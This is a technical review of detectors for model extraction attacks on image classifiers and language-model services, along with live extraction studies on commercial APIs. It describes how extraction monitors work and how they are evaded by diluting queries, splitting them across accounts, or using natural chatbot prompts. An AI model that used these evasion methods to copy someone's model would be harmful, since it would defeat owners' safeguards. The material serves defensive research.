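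These results are for a threshold of 0.25 and assume that every benign customer sends images from familiar classes. In the earlier test, the same threshold flagged images from unfamiliar classes for two of the three targets. An owner who wanted to serve customers who send such images would have to raise the threshold, and the extractor might then learn more before being detected.

### FDINet

FDINet, by Yao and colleagues, picks anchors for each class, which are 20 or 100 training images that the target classifies with high confidence. When a query arrives, it compares the target's internal features for that image with those for the predicted class's anchors, at five layers of the network. With 100 anchors, this gives 500 distances per query.

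A small classifier then decides from these distances whether the query looks like extraction. Yao and colleagues trained it on the target's own training images and a set of outside images. FDINet averages the decisions over a batch and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold, which they set at three standard deviations above the mean for benign validation data.

The results for batches of 50 queries were strong. Each range covers two attacks.

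| Target | Altered seeds | Natural photographs | Generated images | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90–93% | 80–82% | 98–100% | 1.7–4.1% |
| Traffic signs | 90% | 96–100% | 100% | 0% |
| Faces | 97% | 84–97% | 100% | 0–0.3% |
| Skin disease | 93% | 89–90% | 97–100% | 0% |

Yao and colleagues describe FDINet as needing no knowledge of how the extractor selects images. But for three of the four targets, the outside images used to train the detector came from the same collections as the extractor's natural photographs. Although the individual images didn't overlap, a real owner wouldn't know which collection an extractor would use. The face classifier is a fairer test because the detector and the extractor used different collections. FDINet still caught most of the natural-photograph batches in that test, so the shared collections can't explain all of its success.

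Some of the attacks FDINet detected weren't worth stopping because they produced poor copies of the target. On traffic signs, the correct class was among the Knockoff Nets substitute's top three predictions only 34% of the time, while the target's top prediction was correct 91% of the time. A high detection rate on this attack doesn't show that FDINet would detect one that produced a useful copy.

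### The account-aware detector

Mei and colleagues' detector, Account-aware Distribution Discrepancy (ADD), also uses the target's internal features but doesn't train a classifier. For each class c, it stores the mean μ_c and covariance matrix Σ_c of the training images' features. The covariance matrix describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

ADD keeps a window of N recent queries from each account and groups them by predicted class. If n_c of them fall in class c, with average m_c and covariance S_c, the account's score is

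Σ (n_c/N) × [‖μ_c − m_c‖² + tr(Σ_c + S_c − 2(Σ_c S_c)^½)],

where the outer sum is over the classes in the window and tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. ADD raises an alarm if the score is too high.

With a single feature, the expression in brackets is the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose an account sends 64 images, and the target classifies 48 as ships and 16 as dogs. The ships' average is 0.5 away from that of the training ships and their standard deviation is the same, so their distance is 0.25. The dogs' average is 2 away from that of the training dogs and their standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, so their distance is 4 + 1 = 5. The score is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 5 ≈ 1.44.

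Comparing traffic with the training data class by class helps customers who use only some of a model's classes. Someone who sends only ship images would look unusual compared with the whole training set, but not compared with the ship images in it. When Mei and colleagues used a single overall comparison instead, the detector did poorly on benign users who sent only a few classes.

They tested ADD with ordinary test images and with benign images from other sources. The last two columns below give the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random extraction example gets a more suspicious score than a random benign one. Random scoring would give 50%.

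| Target's training data | Benign queries | Extraction queries | PRADA | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | MNIST | Clothing | 63.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 85.5% | 97.9% |
| MNIST digits | Postal digits, all ten | Clothing | 34.8% | 98.1% |
| MNIST digits | Postal digits, three of ten | Clothing | 96.9% | 97.6% |
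| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, nine classes | CIFAR-100 | 91.3% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, three classes | CIFAR-100 | 97.5% | 99.7% |

ADD did well in every row, with windows of 8 to 256 queries. An area under the curve of 98% can still mean a fair number of mistakes. For postal digits, when the threshold kept one type of error (false alarms or missed extraction) at 5%, the other was between 8% and 14.5%.

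PRADA's score rose from 34.8% to 96.9% when the benign customer sent images of three digits instead of ten, although the extraction traffic was the same. One benign dataset is therefore not enough to judge a detector.

Mei and colleagues also had the service return random labels to any account that ADD flagged. A Knockoff Nets substitute for CIFAR-10 then reached only 10.29% accuracy, about the same as guessing, compared with 87.11% without the defence. The target lost less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on each of the five datasets. The researchers measured this loss on ordinary test images, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers customers would receive if their images came from other sources.

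### What the detectors need

| Detector | Target's training images | Examples of suspicious images | History from each account |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | no | no | more than 100 distances, plus stored images |
| SEAT | to train the encoder | altered images for training | the account's queries, 500 in its better results |
| VarDetect | yes | noisy versions of training images | last 100 queries |
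| FDINet | yes, and the target's internal features | outside images | 50 queries in the main test |
| ADD | yes, and the target's internal features | no | 8 to 256 recent queries |

These requirements are reasonable for a company that runs its own model, since it normally has the training images and can read the internal features. They would be harder to meet for a cloud platform that hosts customers' models, because it may not have their training data. PRADA could run there, but it still needs benign queries from each service to set its threshold, because the highest δ without false alarms was 0.96 for digits but 0.87 for traffic signs.

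PRADA and ADD also differ in how much storage they need. Juuti and colleagues estimate that PRADA needs 1 to 30 megabytes per client. ADD stores features instead of images, and a window of 64 queries takes about 64 kilobytes.

A detector has more evidence when it examines more queries, but the extractor also receives more answers before it is detected. In Mei and colleagues' tests, larger query windows generally separated benign from extraction traffic better. The hardest case, a CIFAR-100 classifier that the extractor queried with CIFAR-10 images, needed a window of 256 queries.

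All five detectors can miss an attack that is spread over many accounts. Yao and colleagues therefore added a test that compares the features of queries from different accounts and links accounts whose features it can't distinguish statistically. They report an accuracy above 91% in a simulation with 100 clients, 2 to 20 of them working together. To save time, the test skips accounts that FDINet has already classified as benign. It had trouble separating Knockoff Nets from another attack that used the same images. Similar traffic doesn't prove cooperation, since two hospitals might send similar scans.

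An extractor who knows how a detector works can often weaken or avoid it by mixing in ordinary images or using several accounts, though this usually takes more queries.

### Whether extraction queries really look different

Mei and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of detection relies on the assumption that benign queries resemble the training data more than extraction queries do. VarDetect and FDINet rely on the same assumption. PRADA and SEAT rely on a related one, that extraction queries have unusual relationships to each other.

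Atli and colleagues tested how far the first assumption holds for natural photographs. They trained a filter to separate each target's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs, then tried it on other ImageNet photographs and on the target's test images. The filter classifies each image separately, without using earlier queries.

| Target | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
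| Retina images | 99% | 1% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 4% |
| Bird species | 93% | 7% |
| Caltech objects | 63% | 44% |

The filter works well for specialized targets but is nearly useless for Caltech's everyday objects, which also appear in many ImageNet photographs. The results hardly changed when the extractor used photographs from a different collection, OpenImages. These rates are per image, so even the 7% for birds would be a nuisance. A customer with 100 bird photographs would have about seven wrongly flagged.

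Atli and colleagues expect any detector that looks for unfamiliar images to do no better than guessing against an extractor who has collected images like those the target normally receives. Mei and colleagues exclude this extractor from their threat model because someone with enough such images has little need to steal the model, much the same reason Shafran and colleagues gave. This reasoning doesn't cover extractors who want a copy that makes the same mistakes as the target.

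FDINet caught extractors who used images of the kind the target classifies, such as faces and skin lesions. This doesn't necessarily contradict Atli and colleagues, because those images came from different collections than the target's training data. Atli and colleagues point out that benchmark datasets have recognizable characteristics. A detector can therefore succeed by learning which dataset an image comes from, without learning anything about extraction.

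This matters because honest customers also have their own images. For the skin-disease classifier, both the extractor's photographs and the outside images used to train FDINet to raise an alarm came from BCN20000, a collection from Barcelona. A Barcelona hospital that used the service for its own patients would probably trigger the same alarm. The 0% false positive rate applies only to test images from the same dataset as the target's training data.

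In *Protecting Object Detection Models From Model Extraction Attack via Feature Space Coverage*, Li, Pu and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that an extractor has to send familiar images. They study object detectors, which locate and name objects in a picture and return little for unfamiliar images. The extractor also needs a wide variety of familiar images, so Li and colleagues measure how quickly an account's queries cover the range of features in the training data. If coverage grows too fast, the service slightly shifts the boxes around large objects and checks whether the account's later queries contain fewer large objects, as an extractor's might.

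For two of the three kinds of target, both the benign users and the extractors sent images from datasets other than the training set, so a detector couldn't succeed just by recognizing the training set. The exception is the target trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, because one of its two benign datasets, LVIS, consists of COCO images with new labels. For each target, Li and colleagues tested 8 extraction streams and 20 benign ones. Their detector classified 86% to 100% of the streams correctly, with a false positive rate of 0% to 15%, where each false alarm adds five percentage points.

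They also adapted PRADA and ADD, two detectors designed for image classifiers, to object detection. The adapted detectors classified only 39% to 68% of the streams correctly and flagged 40% to 75% of the benign users. A detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 71%, because 20 of the 28 streams were benign. PRADA or ADD might not fail in the same way on an image classifier. A direct test would draw benign and extraction queries from the same outside dataset, so that only the way the extractor chooses or alters images could reveal the attack.

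## Detection experiments on language-model traffic

Customers of a traffic-sign classifier mostly send pictures of traffic signs, so an extractor who sends anything else stands out. Customers of a general chatbot send homework, code, recipes and medical questions, so an extractor's question about cell biology looks like anyone else's. Detection experiments on text therefore usually test queries in groups, which can have an unusual mix of topics or phrasing even if each query is ordinary.

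### Comparing a window with past traffic

The detector that Liu and colleagues published in June 2026 uses an encoder, which is a small language model, to turn each query into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that queries with similar meanings are close together. It then uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the statistic that VarDetect applies to images, to measure how far a traffic window is from a sample of past benign traffic. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the window.

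MMD requires a similarity score for any two embeddings, known as a kernel. Liu and colleagues use the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The number σ sets how fast it falls, and they average the results for four values of it. For a reference sample x₁ to x_m and a window y₁ to y_n, the estimate is

MMD² = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

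This is the average similarity within the reference sample, plus the average similarity within the window, minus twice the average similarity between the two. Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 between two benign queries, 0.7 between two extraction queries, and 0.4 between a benign query and an extraction query. A window of extraction queries then scores about 0.6 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.5, while a benign window scores about 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0.

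The threshold depends only on benign traffic, as it does for most of the image detectors. Liu and colleagues computed MMD² for 1,000 pairs of benign samples and set the threshold at the 95th percentile. This should flag about 5% of benign windows, and it flagged 5.3% when they compared each new window with a single reference sample. Their standard version averages the comparisons with 20 reference samples. An average varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold, so the false positive rate fell to 0.3%.

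### Fourteen pairs of datasets

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on fourteen pairs, each with one source of extraction queries and one of benign queries.

| Extraction queries | Benign queries | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Generated medical questions | Medical queries from real chatbot users | 1 |
| Questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, inside a prompt template | SQuAD questions without the template | 1 |
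| Queries that an attack called MeaeQ builds from Wikipedia text | Hate-speech data, news or film reviews | 4 |
| Random words or whole sentences from Wikipedia | Film reviews, sentence pairs (MNLI), SQuAD or BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions | 8 |

For each pair, they used 80% of the benign queries as reference data and the rest to measure false alarms. They drew 50 windows of 1,500 queries for every condition and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The table gives the share of windows that each detector flagged, averaged over the pairs.

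| Detector | Benign windows | 5% extraction | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

The Mahalanobis detector measures how unusual each query is on its own and averages the results. It beat MMD at the 5% share, but it flagged one benign window in seven. A fairer comparison would set every detector to the same false positive rate. MMD would probably still do well, because on five of the pairs a looser threshold raised its detection at a 5% share from 74.4% to 83.6% and raised false positives only from 0% to 1.6%.

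PRADA and SEAT, which look for unusual distances or similarities among queries to an image classifier, needed changes to work on text. Under their original protocols, they did about as well as flagging accounts at random. PRADA flagged 49.0% of extraction streams and 51.6% of benign ones, and SEAT flagged 15.0% and 14.3%.

SEAT performed poorly partly because it raises an alarm when queries are too similar to each other, and some extraction text was less repetitive than the benign text. When Liu and colleagues let the adapted version also raise an alarm for unusually low similarity, its average true positive rate rose from 33.9% to 78.2%, but its false positive rate rose from 7% to 13%. PRADA and SEAT can still work on the altered images they were designed for, but their results on images are little evidence of how well they work on text.

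### Why dilution hides extraction

MMD's detection rate falls from 100% to 59% as the extraction share falls to 5%, and the reason follows from the definition of MMD. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, show that the kernel assigns each distribution of queries a mean point in an abstract space, and that MMD is the distance between two such points. Call the mean points μ_b for benign traffic and μ_a for extraction. If a fraction ρ of a window is extraction, its mean point is (1 − ρ)μ_b + ρμ_a. Subtracting μ_b gives

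(1 − ρ)μ_b + ρμ_a − μ_b = ρ(μ_a − μ_b),

and therefore

MMD² = ρ²‖μ_a − μ_b‖².

When extraction makes up 10% of a window, MMD² is 1/100 of its value for a pure extraction window, and at 5% it is 1/400. In the example with similarities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4, a 5% share lowers MMD² from 0.5 to 0.00125.

A larger window helps because it reduces random variation in the estimate. Gretton and colleagues show that the smallest distance the test can detect shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Here the distance is proportional to the share ρ, so detecting a share half as large takes about four times as many queries. Detection should therefore depend mainly on nρ², where n is the number of queries in the window. The window-size results, from five of the pairs, follow the predicted order.

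| Queries in window | Extraction share | Extraction queries | nρ² | Windows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 0.25 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 1 | 4.8% |
| 1,500 | 5% | 75 | 3.75 | 74.4% |
| 1,500 | 10% | 150 | 15 | 93.6% |

When at least half of the queries were extraction, the detector flagged nearly every window, even with windows of only 100 queries. The 1,500-query window therefore helps mainly when other traffic dilutes the extraction queries, as in a stream that combines many accounts. However, it delays the alarm until 1,500 queries have arrived.

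### Extraction in the reference data

An operator's past traffic may already contain undetected extraction. Liu and colleagues simulated this by adding extraction queries to the reference data, then recomputed the threshold.

| Extraction in reference data | Benign windows flagged | 5% extraction | 10% extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
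| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The same algebra explains these numbers. If a fraction c of the reference data is extraction, the distance between a window and the reference is proportional to the difference between ρ and c. The detector flagged 57% to 63% of windows in the four cells where ρ and c differ by five percentage points, 90% and 94% where they differ by ten, and almost none where they are equal. With 5% contamination, the detector therefore flags clean traffic as anomalous and accepts a window with 5% extraction as normal.

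The detector still flagged every pure extraction window at all four contamination levels. Contamination therefore mainly makes diluted extraction harder to detect, and at 5% or more it also causes so many false alarms that an operator would probably notice. In this test the contamination came from the same attack as the test windows, which is the worst case. An old extraction campaign about medicine, for example, would do less to hide a new one about mathematics.

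### Natural prompts from a fixed pool

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, published in October 2026, reports a much less favourable result for MMD. The benchmark ran three detectors on 1,000 queries from each of two attacks, SeqKD and QEDKS. SeqKD takes its queries from the benchmark's fixed pool, mostly requests from real chatbot users, while QEDKS generates nearly all of its own.

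| Detector | SeqKD windows flagged | QEDKS windows flagged | Benign windows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% (0 of 20) | 100% (20 of 20) | 0% (0 of 4) |
| PRADA | 5% (1 of 20) | 0% (0 of 20) | 25% (1 of 4) |
| SEAT | 5% (1 of 20) | 100% (20 of 20) | 0% (0 of 4) |

MMD and SEAT flagged all the generated queries and almost none of the natural ones. The windows held only 50 queries, compared with 1,500 in the June experiment, and this difference might explain the failure on SeqKD.

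However, every SeqKD window consisted entirely of extraction queries, so nρ² was 50. MMD flagged more than half of the 1,500-query windows with a 5% share of extraction queries, where nρ² was only 3.75. It also flagged every 50-query QEDKS window. The rule is only approximate for such small samples, and the benchmark had just 16 benign windows for setting its thresholds. Even so, the small window could explain why MMD missed every SeqKD window only if SeqKD's prompts were very close to the benign ones.

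The benchmark doesn't name the source of its benign queries, but they may well have come from the same pool as SeqKD's, or from a similar collection of chats. If so, μ_a and μ_b would be nearly equal, MMD² would be close to zero at any window size, and 0 out of 20 would be the correct score for a test that compares two samples from one distribution. Repeating the test with 1,500-query windows and benign prompts from a different collection of chats would show how much window size and prompt source each contribute to the score.

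The missed detection may not have harmed the owner much, because SeqKD, unlike QEDKS, had not detectably changed how often the benchmark's Qwen substitute agreed with its target.

### Extraction or an unfamiliar dataset

The June experiment also suggests that MMD responds to the source of the queries. Eight of its pairs compare Wikipedia text, either random words or whole sentences, with the same four benign datasets. The table gives the share of windows flagged when 5% of the queries were extraction queries.

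| Benign queries | Random words | Wikipedia sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 88.0% | 52.7% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| SQuAD | 86.0% | 4.0% |
| BoolQ | 90.7% | 4.0% |

SQuAD and BoolQ were built from Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia sentences therefore stand out fairly clearly among film reviews but hardly at all among questions about Wikipedia, though the extractor uses them the same way in both cases. Even at a 10% share, MMD flagged only 61% of the SQuAD windows and 51% of the BoolQ windows, compared with at least 99% for each of the other twelve pairs.

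In the template pair, the extraction and benign queries come from the same dataset, yet MMD flagged every window with 5% extraction, probably because it detected the template. Many honest customers also use templates, for example to put their own users' questions inside a standard prompt, but the benign traffic in this pair has no templated queries. The 0% false positive rate therefore doesn't measure how often MMD would flag those customers.

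Recognizing query text from an unusual source can still help detect extraction. Legitimate users have little reason to send encyclopedia sentences to a film-review classifier, but an extractor without any reviews might have to. The signal is much weaker for a general chatbot, because extractors can easily find ordinary prompts.

### Tests on real weeks of chat

A harder test uses benign traffic that changes over time, as real traffic does. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran such a test on WildChat, a public log of real chatbot conversations, treating each internet address as an account. Each window covered one week. Khilar replaced 50 accounts with simulated extractors that together sent about 1,640 queries a week, and counted a detection only if the detector raised an alarm with the extractors present but not without them.

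One detector was the MMD test, with a threshold chosen using past weeks' traffic to give a 1% false positive rate. The actual rate was 11.6%. Liu and colleagues took their benign windows and reference data from a random split of one dataset, so the two had the same mix of topics. But real users' interests change from week to week, and MMD can't distinguish that change from extraction.

Detection depended on what the extractors asked. MMD detected them in 60% of weeks when they used a dataset of generated mathematics problems, 32% with generated coding problems, and only 1% with a broad set of generated instructions or random prompts from real users. The extractors sent more than 1,500 queries a week and made up at least 14% of the accounts, so a small window can't explain the 1% detection rate. This makes a shared source the more likely explanation for the SeqKD result as well.

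Khilar also built a detector that looks for groups of accounts whose queries depart from normal traffic in the same way. An early version caught the mathematics extractors in 93% of weeks and raised false alarms in 0.7%. Khilar had expected it to respond to machine-generated data, but in later runs it caught extractors more often when they used human-written questions than when they used machine-generated ones (94% against 79%). In 79% to 80% of weeks, it also flagged benign groups that were only testing the chatbot on a public mathematics benchmark, about as often as it flagged extractors. Khilar concludes that it detects a shared shift in topic, whatever its cause.

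It also flagged only 12% to 31% of the extractors present, though nearly all the accounts it flagged were extractors. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, tries to catch more extractors by using the timing of requests.

To reduce the risk of tuning the method to the data, Khilar froze an improved version and ran it once on 17 later weeks. It caught the mathematics extractors every week, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. But the extractors were still a large part of each window. When they made up 2.5% of the accounts or less, Khilar found no detector that caught many campaigns while keeping false alarms near the intended rate.

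Benign lookalikes limit how often any detector of this kind can catch an extractor. Suppose that in a fraction π of weeks, some honest group sends exactly the kind of queries an extractor would. The detector can't flag the extractor without also flagging the honest group, so if it raises false alarms in at most a fraction α of all benign weeks, it can catch the extractor in at most α/π of weeks. For example, if an honest benchmark run happens in one week out of 20 and the operator accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the limit is 20%. The limit applies whatever statistic the detector uses, unless it has information other than the queries.

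### How much a low false positive rate proves

An experiment with few benign windows can't establish a low false positive rate, even if it has no false alarms. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in N independent windows is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the rate, which is about 3/N when N is large.

| Benign windows, none flagged | The true rate could still be |
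|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* uses only four held-out benign windows, so it provides almost no evidence about false alarms. PRADA's 25% false alarm rate comes from one flagged window. The benchmark provides better evidence about missed extraction. MMD missed SeqKD 20 times in a row, which would happen at most about 5% of the time if its true positive rate were 14% or higher.

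Liu and colleagues tested 150 benign windows for each pair, and MMD flagged none of them for nine of the fourteen pairs. But the windows for each seed are not independent, because they come from the same held-out queries and use the same reference data. For example, the Mahalanobis detector's false positive rate on the medical pair averaged 33.3% over the three seeds, with a standard deviation of 47.1 points. It therefore flagged all 50 benign windows with one seed and none with the other two, so the 150 windows were closer to three independent observations.

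Khilar makes the same correction for the chat data. The improved detector raised no alarms across 960 benign windows, but these came from only 24 weeks. Using weeks as the unit puts the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at about 12%, compared with about 0.3% if the windows were independent.

Suppose that MMD's false positive rate is 0.3%, and that one window in 10,000 contains a 10% share of extraction. Out of a million windows, 100 contain extraction and 999,900 don't. The detector raises 93.7% × 100 ≈ 94 genuine alarms and 0.3% × 999,900 ≈ 3,000 false ones, so about 3% of its alarms are genuine. If the share of extraction is 5% instead, about 2% of alarms are genuine. The false positive rate could also be 2%, because 150 windows without an alarm are too few to rule that out. At that rate, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be genuine.

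The false positive rate would have to be about 0.009% for half of the alarms to be genuine. Showing a rate that low would take about 32,000 independent benign windows (48 million queries) without a false alarm. Academic datasets of this kind are far too small, but a large provider has enough traffic to run the test on its own logs if it can tell which past traffic was benign.

Counting repeated alarms could improve these odds. An extractor who needs 10,000 queries and hides them at a 10% share would appear in about 67 windows and set off an alarm in most of them. If false alarms were random, few honest customers would set off nearly as many. But an honest customer with an unusual topic or template would probably also set off the detector repeatedly. Alarms are therefore better used to select accounts for review than to close them automatically.

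### Detectability and the quality of the copy

An extractor who knows about the detector can choose queries that look more like benign traffic, but the substitute model may learn less from them. Liu and colleagues tested this trade-off by running two modified versions of MeaeQ against a film-review classifier.

| Query set | Flagged at a 5% share | Substitute's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
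| Original | 84% | 76.4% | 78.3% |
| First modified version | 70% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| Second modified version | 78% | 67.1% | 70.9% |

Both modified versions lost about nine points of accuracy and seven to eight of fidelity, and MMD still flagged every window at shares of 10% or more. It is less clear that the modifications made detection harder, since a drop from 84% to 78% could easily be chance. In the main experiment, the detection rate for the original queries averaged 94.7%, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points between seeds. Two modifications on one dataset also can't show how well a more determined extractor would do.

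Khilar trained a small language model on the data each campaign would have collected and found a larger penalty for evading detection. With 3,000 queries, the detectable mathematics campaign raised the model's score on a mathematics test by 10.4 points. Campaigns that escaped every detector raised it by at most 4.4 points, or 42% as much. These gains represent few test questions (4.4 points is about 18 out of 400), and the answers in the training data came from existing datasets instead of a live target.

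How much an extractor lost by disguising queries also depended on what the substitute could already do. A different small model, which had already learned some mathematics, gained 9.8 points from 100 mathematics prompts and no more from 900. Queries disguised with ordinary text worked equally well. An extractor who starts from a capable open-weight model may therefore lose little by disguising queries, though such a model also has less to learn from the target.

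## Extraction experiments on commercial services

Researchers who build their own target have to guess how a real service processes queries, charges for them and limits them. A few researchers have run extraction attacks on live services instead. Tramèr and colleagues attacked models hosted by Amazon and BigML in 2016. In *Copycat CNN* (2018), Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues copied an emotion-recognition service from Microsoft. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Li and Pang, 2023) compared several providers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one layer of two OpenAI models.

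| Test | Who trained the target | Queries | Query cost | Measure of success | Told the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | the researchers | 278 to 4,013 | 3 to 15 cents on Amazon | fidelity | yes, in February 2016 |
| Correia-Silva and colleagues | Microsoft | 65,660 and 3.4 million | $7 and $342 | accuracy | not mentioned |
| Liang and colleagues | the providers | about 3,000 to 27,000 per set of faces | not given | fidelity and accuracy | not mentioned |
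| Carlini and colleagues | OpenAI | up to 40 million | $1 to $800 | comparison with the real values | yes, in advance |

### Training a model on a commercial platform

Tramèr and colleagues uploaded public data to Amazon and BigML, had each platform train a classifier, and then queried it as a customer would. This setup fell between attacking a local stand-in and attacking someone else's product. The interface, prices and delays were real, but the researchers knew the training data and could keep some of it back for testing. They could not download the Amazon models, so they judged copies of those models by their answers. The copies matched their targets on every input tested.

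BigML's target was a decision tree, which puts an input through a series of questions that ends at a leaf. BigML returned a different confidence score for almost every leaf, so the researchers could usually tell from the score which leaf an input had reached. To find where the tree split the data, they changed one feature at a time and checked whether the answer changed. For a tree with 26 leaves, this took 1,722 queries, or 1,150 when they used BigML's option to leave features blank. A laboratory run on a tree for the same data had taken the same number of queries.

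On Amazon, extracting a handwritten-digit classifier took 650 queries, again the same number as in the laboratory. But the researchers had turned off a default setting that sorts each numeric feature into ranges before training. With the setting on, an extractor has to find the edges of those ranges before solving for the parameters. A two-feature model that took three queries to extract in the laboratory took 278 on Amazon, and an income classifier took 1,485 instead of 109. Amazon's documentation didn't describe all of this processing, so the researchers guessed at the rest and tested their guesses by trying to extract the model.

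Testing on a local target without the hidden step would therefore have underestimated the number of queries by a factor of 14 or more, although even the larger attack cost only 15 cents.

This design can't show how a provider protects its own products, which it may watch more closely than a customer's small model. It is also harder to use with language models. Researchers can fine-tune a provider's model on their own data, but the original training data stays hidden. They can also rent a hosted open-weight model, but the host may not serve exactly the model it advertises. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of nine commercial hosts in mid-2024, in which 11 of 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models had output distributions that differed from those of the published weights. Anyone using a hosted model as a known target should first compare its answers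 with those of a local copy.

### Microsoft's emotion service

Correia-Silva and colleagues attacked the Azure Emotion API, a model Microsoft had trained to name the emotion on a face. They sent it 3.4 million photographs, nearly all from ImageNet, and trained a substitute on the labels it returned. The queries took just under four days at ten per second, probably because of a rate limit. The pricing tier they used required customers to mark the face in each picture, so the researchers marked the whole picture, whether or not it contained a face.

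They also ran the attack on a local target, using the same images. The table gives accuracy on a public set of test faces, averaged over seven emotions.

| Model | Microsoft's service as target | Local target |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 35.1% | 88.7% |
| Substitute trained on unrelated photographs | 34.1% | 83.0% |
| Substitute trained on posed faces | 35.4% | 83.4% |
| Substitute trained on both | 34.8% | 87.4% |

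With unrelated photographs, the substitute reached 97.3% of the live service's accuracy, compared with 93.7% of the local target's. The researchers didn't measure fidelity, which is how often a substitute agrees with its target, and accuracies this low are weak evidence of it. The higher percentage therefore doesn't show that the live service was easier to copy.

In a control from the local experiment, a network trained on the same posed faces with their true labels reached 82.5%, while the one trained with Microsoft's labels reached 35.4%. The substitute had clearly learned from the service's answers, including wrong ones. But an extractor who only wanted an accurate classifier for faces like these would have done far better with the true labels.

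### Comparing providers

Liang and colleagues measured fidelity directly by using 80% of each public dataset as queries and testing whether the substitute model agreed with the service on the remaining 20%.

| Faces | Queries | Amazon | Face++ | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB, from the internet | 12,000 | 63.5% | 66.8% | 85.0% |
| ExpW, from social events | 27,000 | 71.1% | 68.4% | 84.3% |
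| FER+, small black-and-white pictures | 3,000 | 63.2% | 64.3% | 80.4% |
| KDEF, posed and exaggerated | about 3,000 | 77.8% | 73.6% | – |

Microsoft's service was the easiest to copy, but an outsider can't tell why. Liang and colleagues suggest differences in training data and processing, and note that Amazon's service had eight emotion classes instead of seven. One figure is missing because Microsoft closed its service over concerns about misuse, so nobody can now repeat either study's attack on it.

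The result also depends heavily on the test images. The substitute trained on KDEF agreed with Amazon's service on 78% of KDEF faces but on only 33% to 37% of faces from the other three datasets. Outsiders don't know what pictures a service's customers send, so they can't tell which of these figures is closer to the substitute's fidelity on those pictures.

Even two live tests of the same service can be hard to compare. CloudLeak, an attack published in 2020, reported 81% fidelity and 58% accuracy against Face++ on KDEF, while Liang and colleagues got 74% and 66%. They point to differences in test data and in how the substitutes were initialized, but the service could also have changed between the tests.

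### Changes over time

To study such changes, Liang and colleagues used HAPI, a public record of about 1.8 million queries sent to commercial services between 2020 and 2022, with the services' answers. They trained substitute models on each year's answers.

| Service and data | Period | Labels that stayed the same | Change in fidelity, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, FER+ faces | 2020–2021 | 96.1% | +5.9 |
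| Microsoft, RAF-DB faces | 2020–2021 | 99.8% | +1.1 |
| Google, ExpW faces | 2020–2021 | 90.8% | −0.5 |
| Amazon, film reviews | 2020–2021 | 83.2% | −2.4 |
| Amazon, film reviews | 2021–2022 | 99.4% | −0.2 |

Amazon's sentiment service changed its answer on about one review in six within a year, then hardly changed the next year. Fidelity did not consistently rise or fall, and Liang and colleagues suspect that most of the providers had no specific defence against extraction. The evidence is limited because recorded answers could reveal a defence that alters answers but not one that blocks accounts. HAPI also recorded only the highest confidence score, so the researchers had to assume the others were equal to one another.

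Google's emotion service gave five verbal ratings, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", instead of exact scores. When Liang and colleagues rounded the other services' scores in a similar way, fidelity fell by an average of 1.7 points for Amazon and changed little for Face++.

### A laboratory check

Liang and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier of their own to check their setup. Methods meant to save queries worked much better on this local target than on the live services. Semi-supervised learning, one such method, also trains the substitute on images that the extractor never sends to the target. With limited query budgets, it raised fidelity by 7 to 30 points on the local target, but by an average of about 1 point on Microsoft's service and 6 on Amazon's. Selecting which images to send, as ActiveThief does, added 3 to 10 points locally, but its effect on live services ranged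 from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 0.8.

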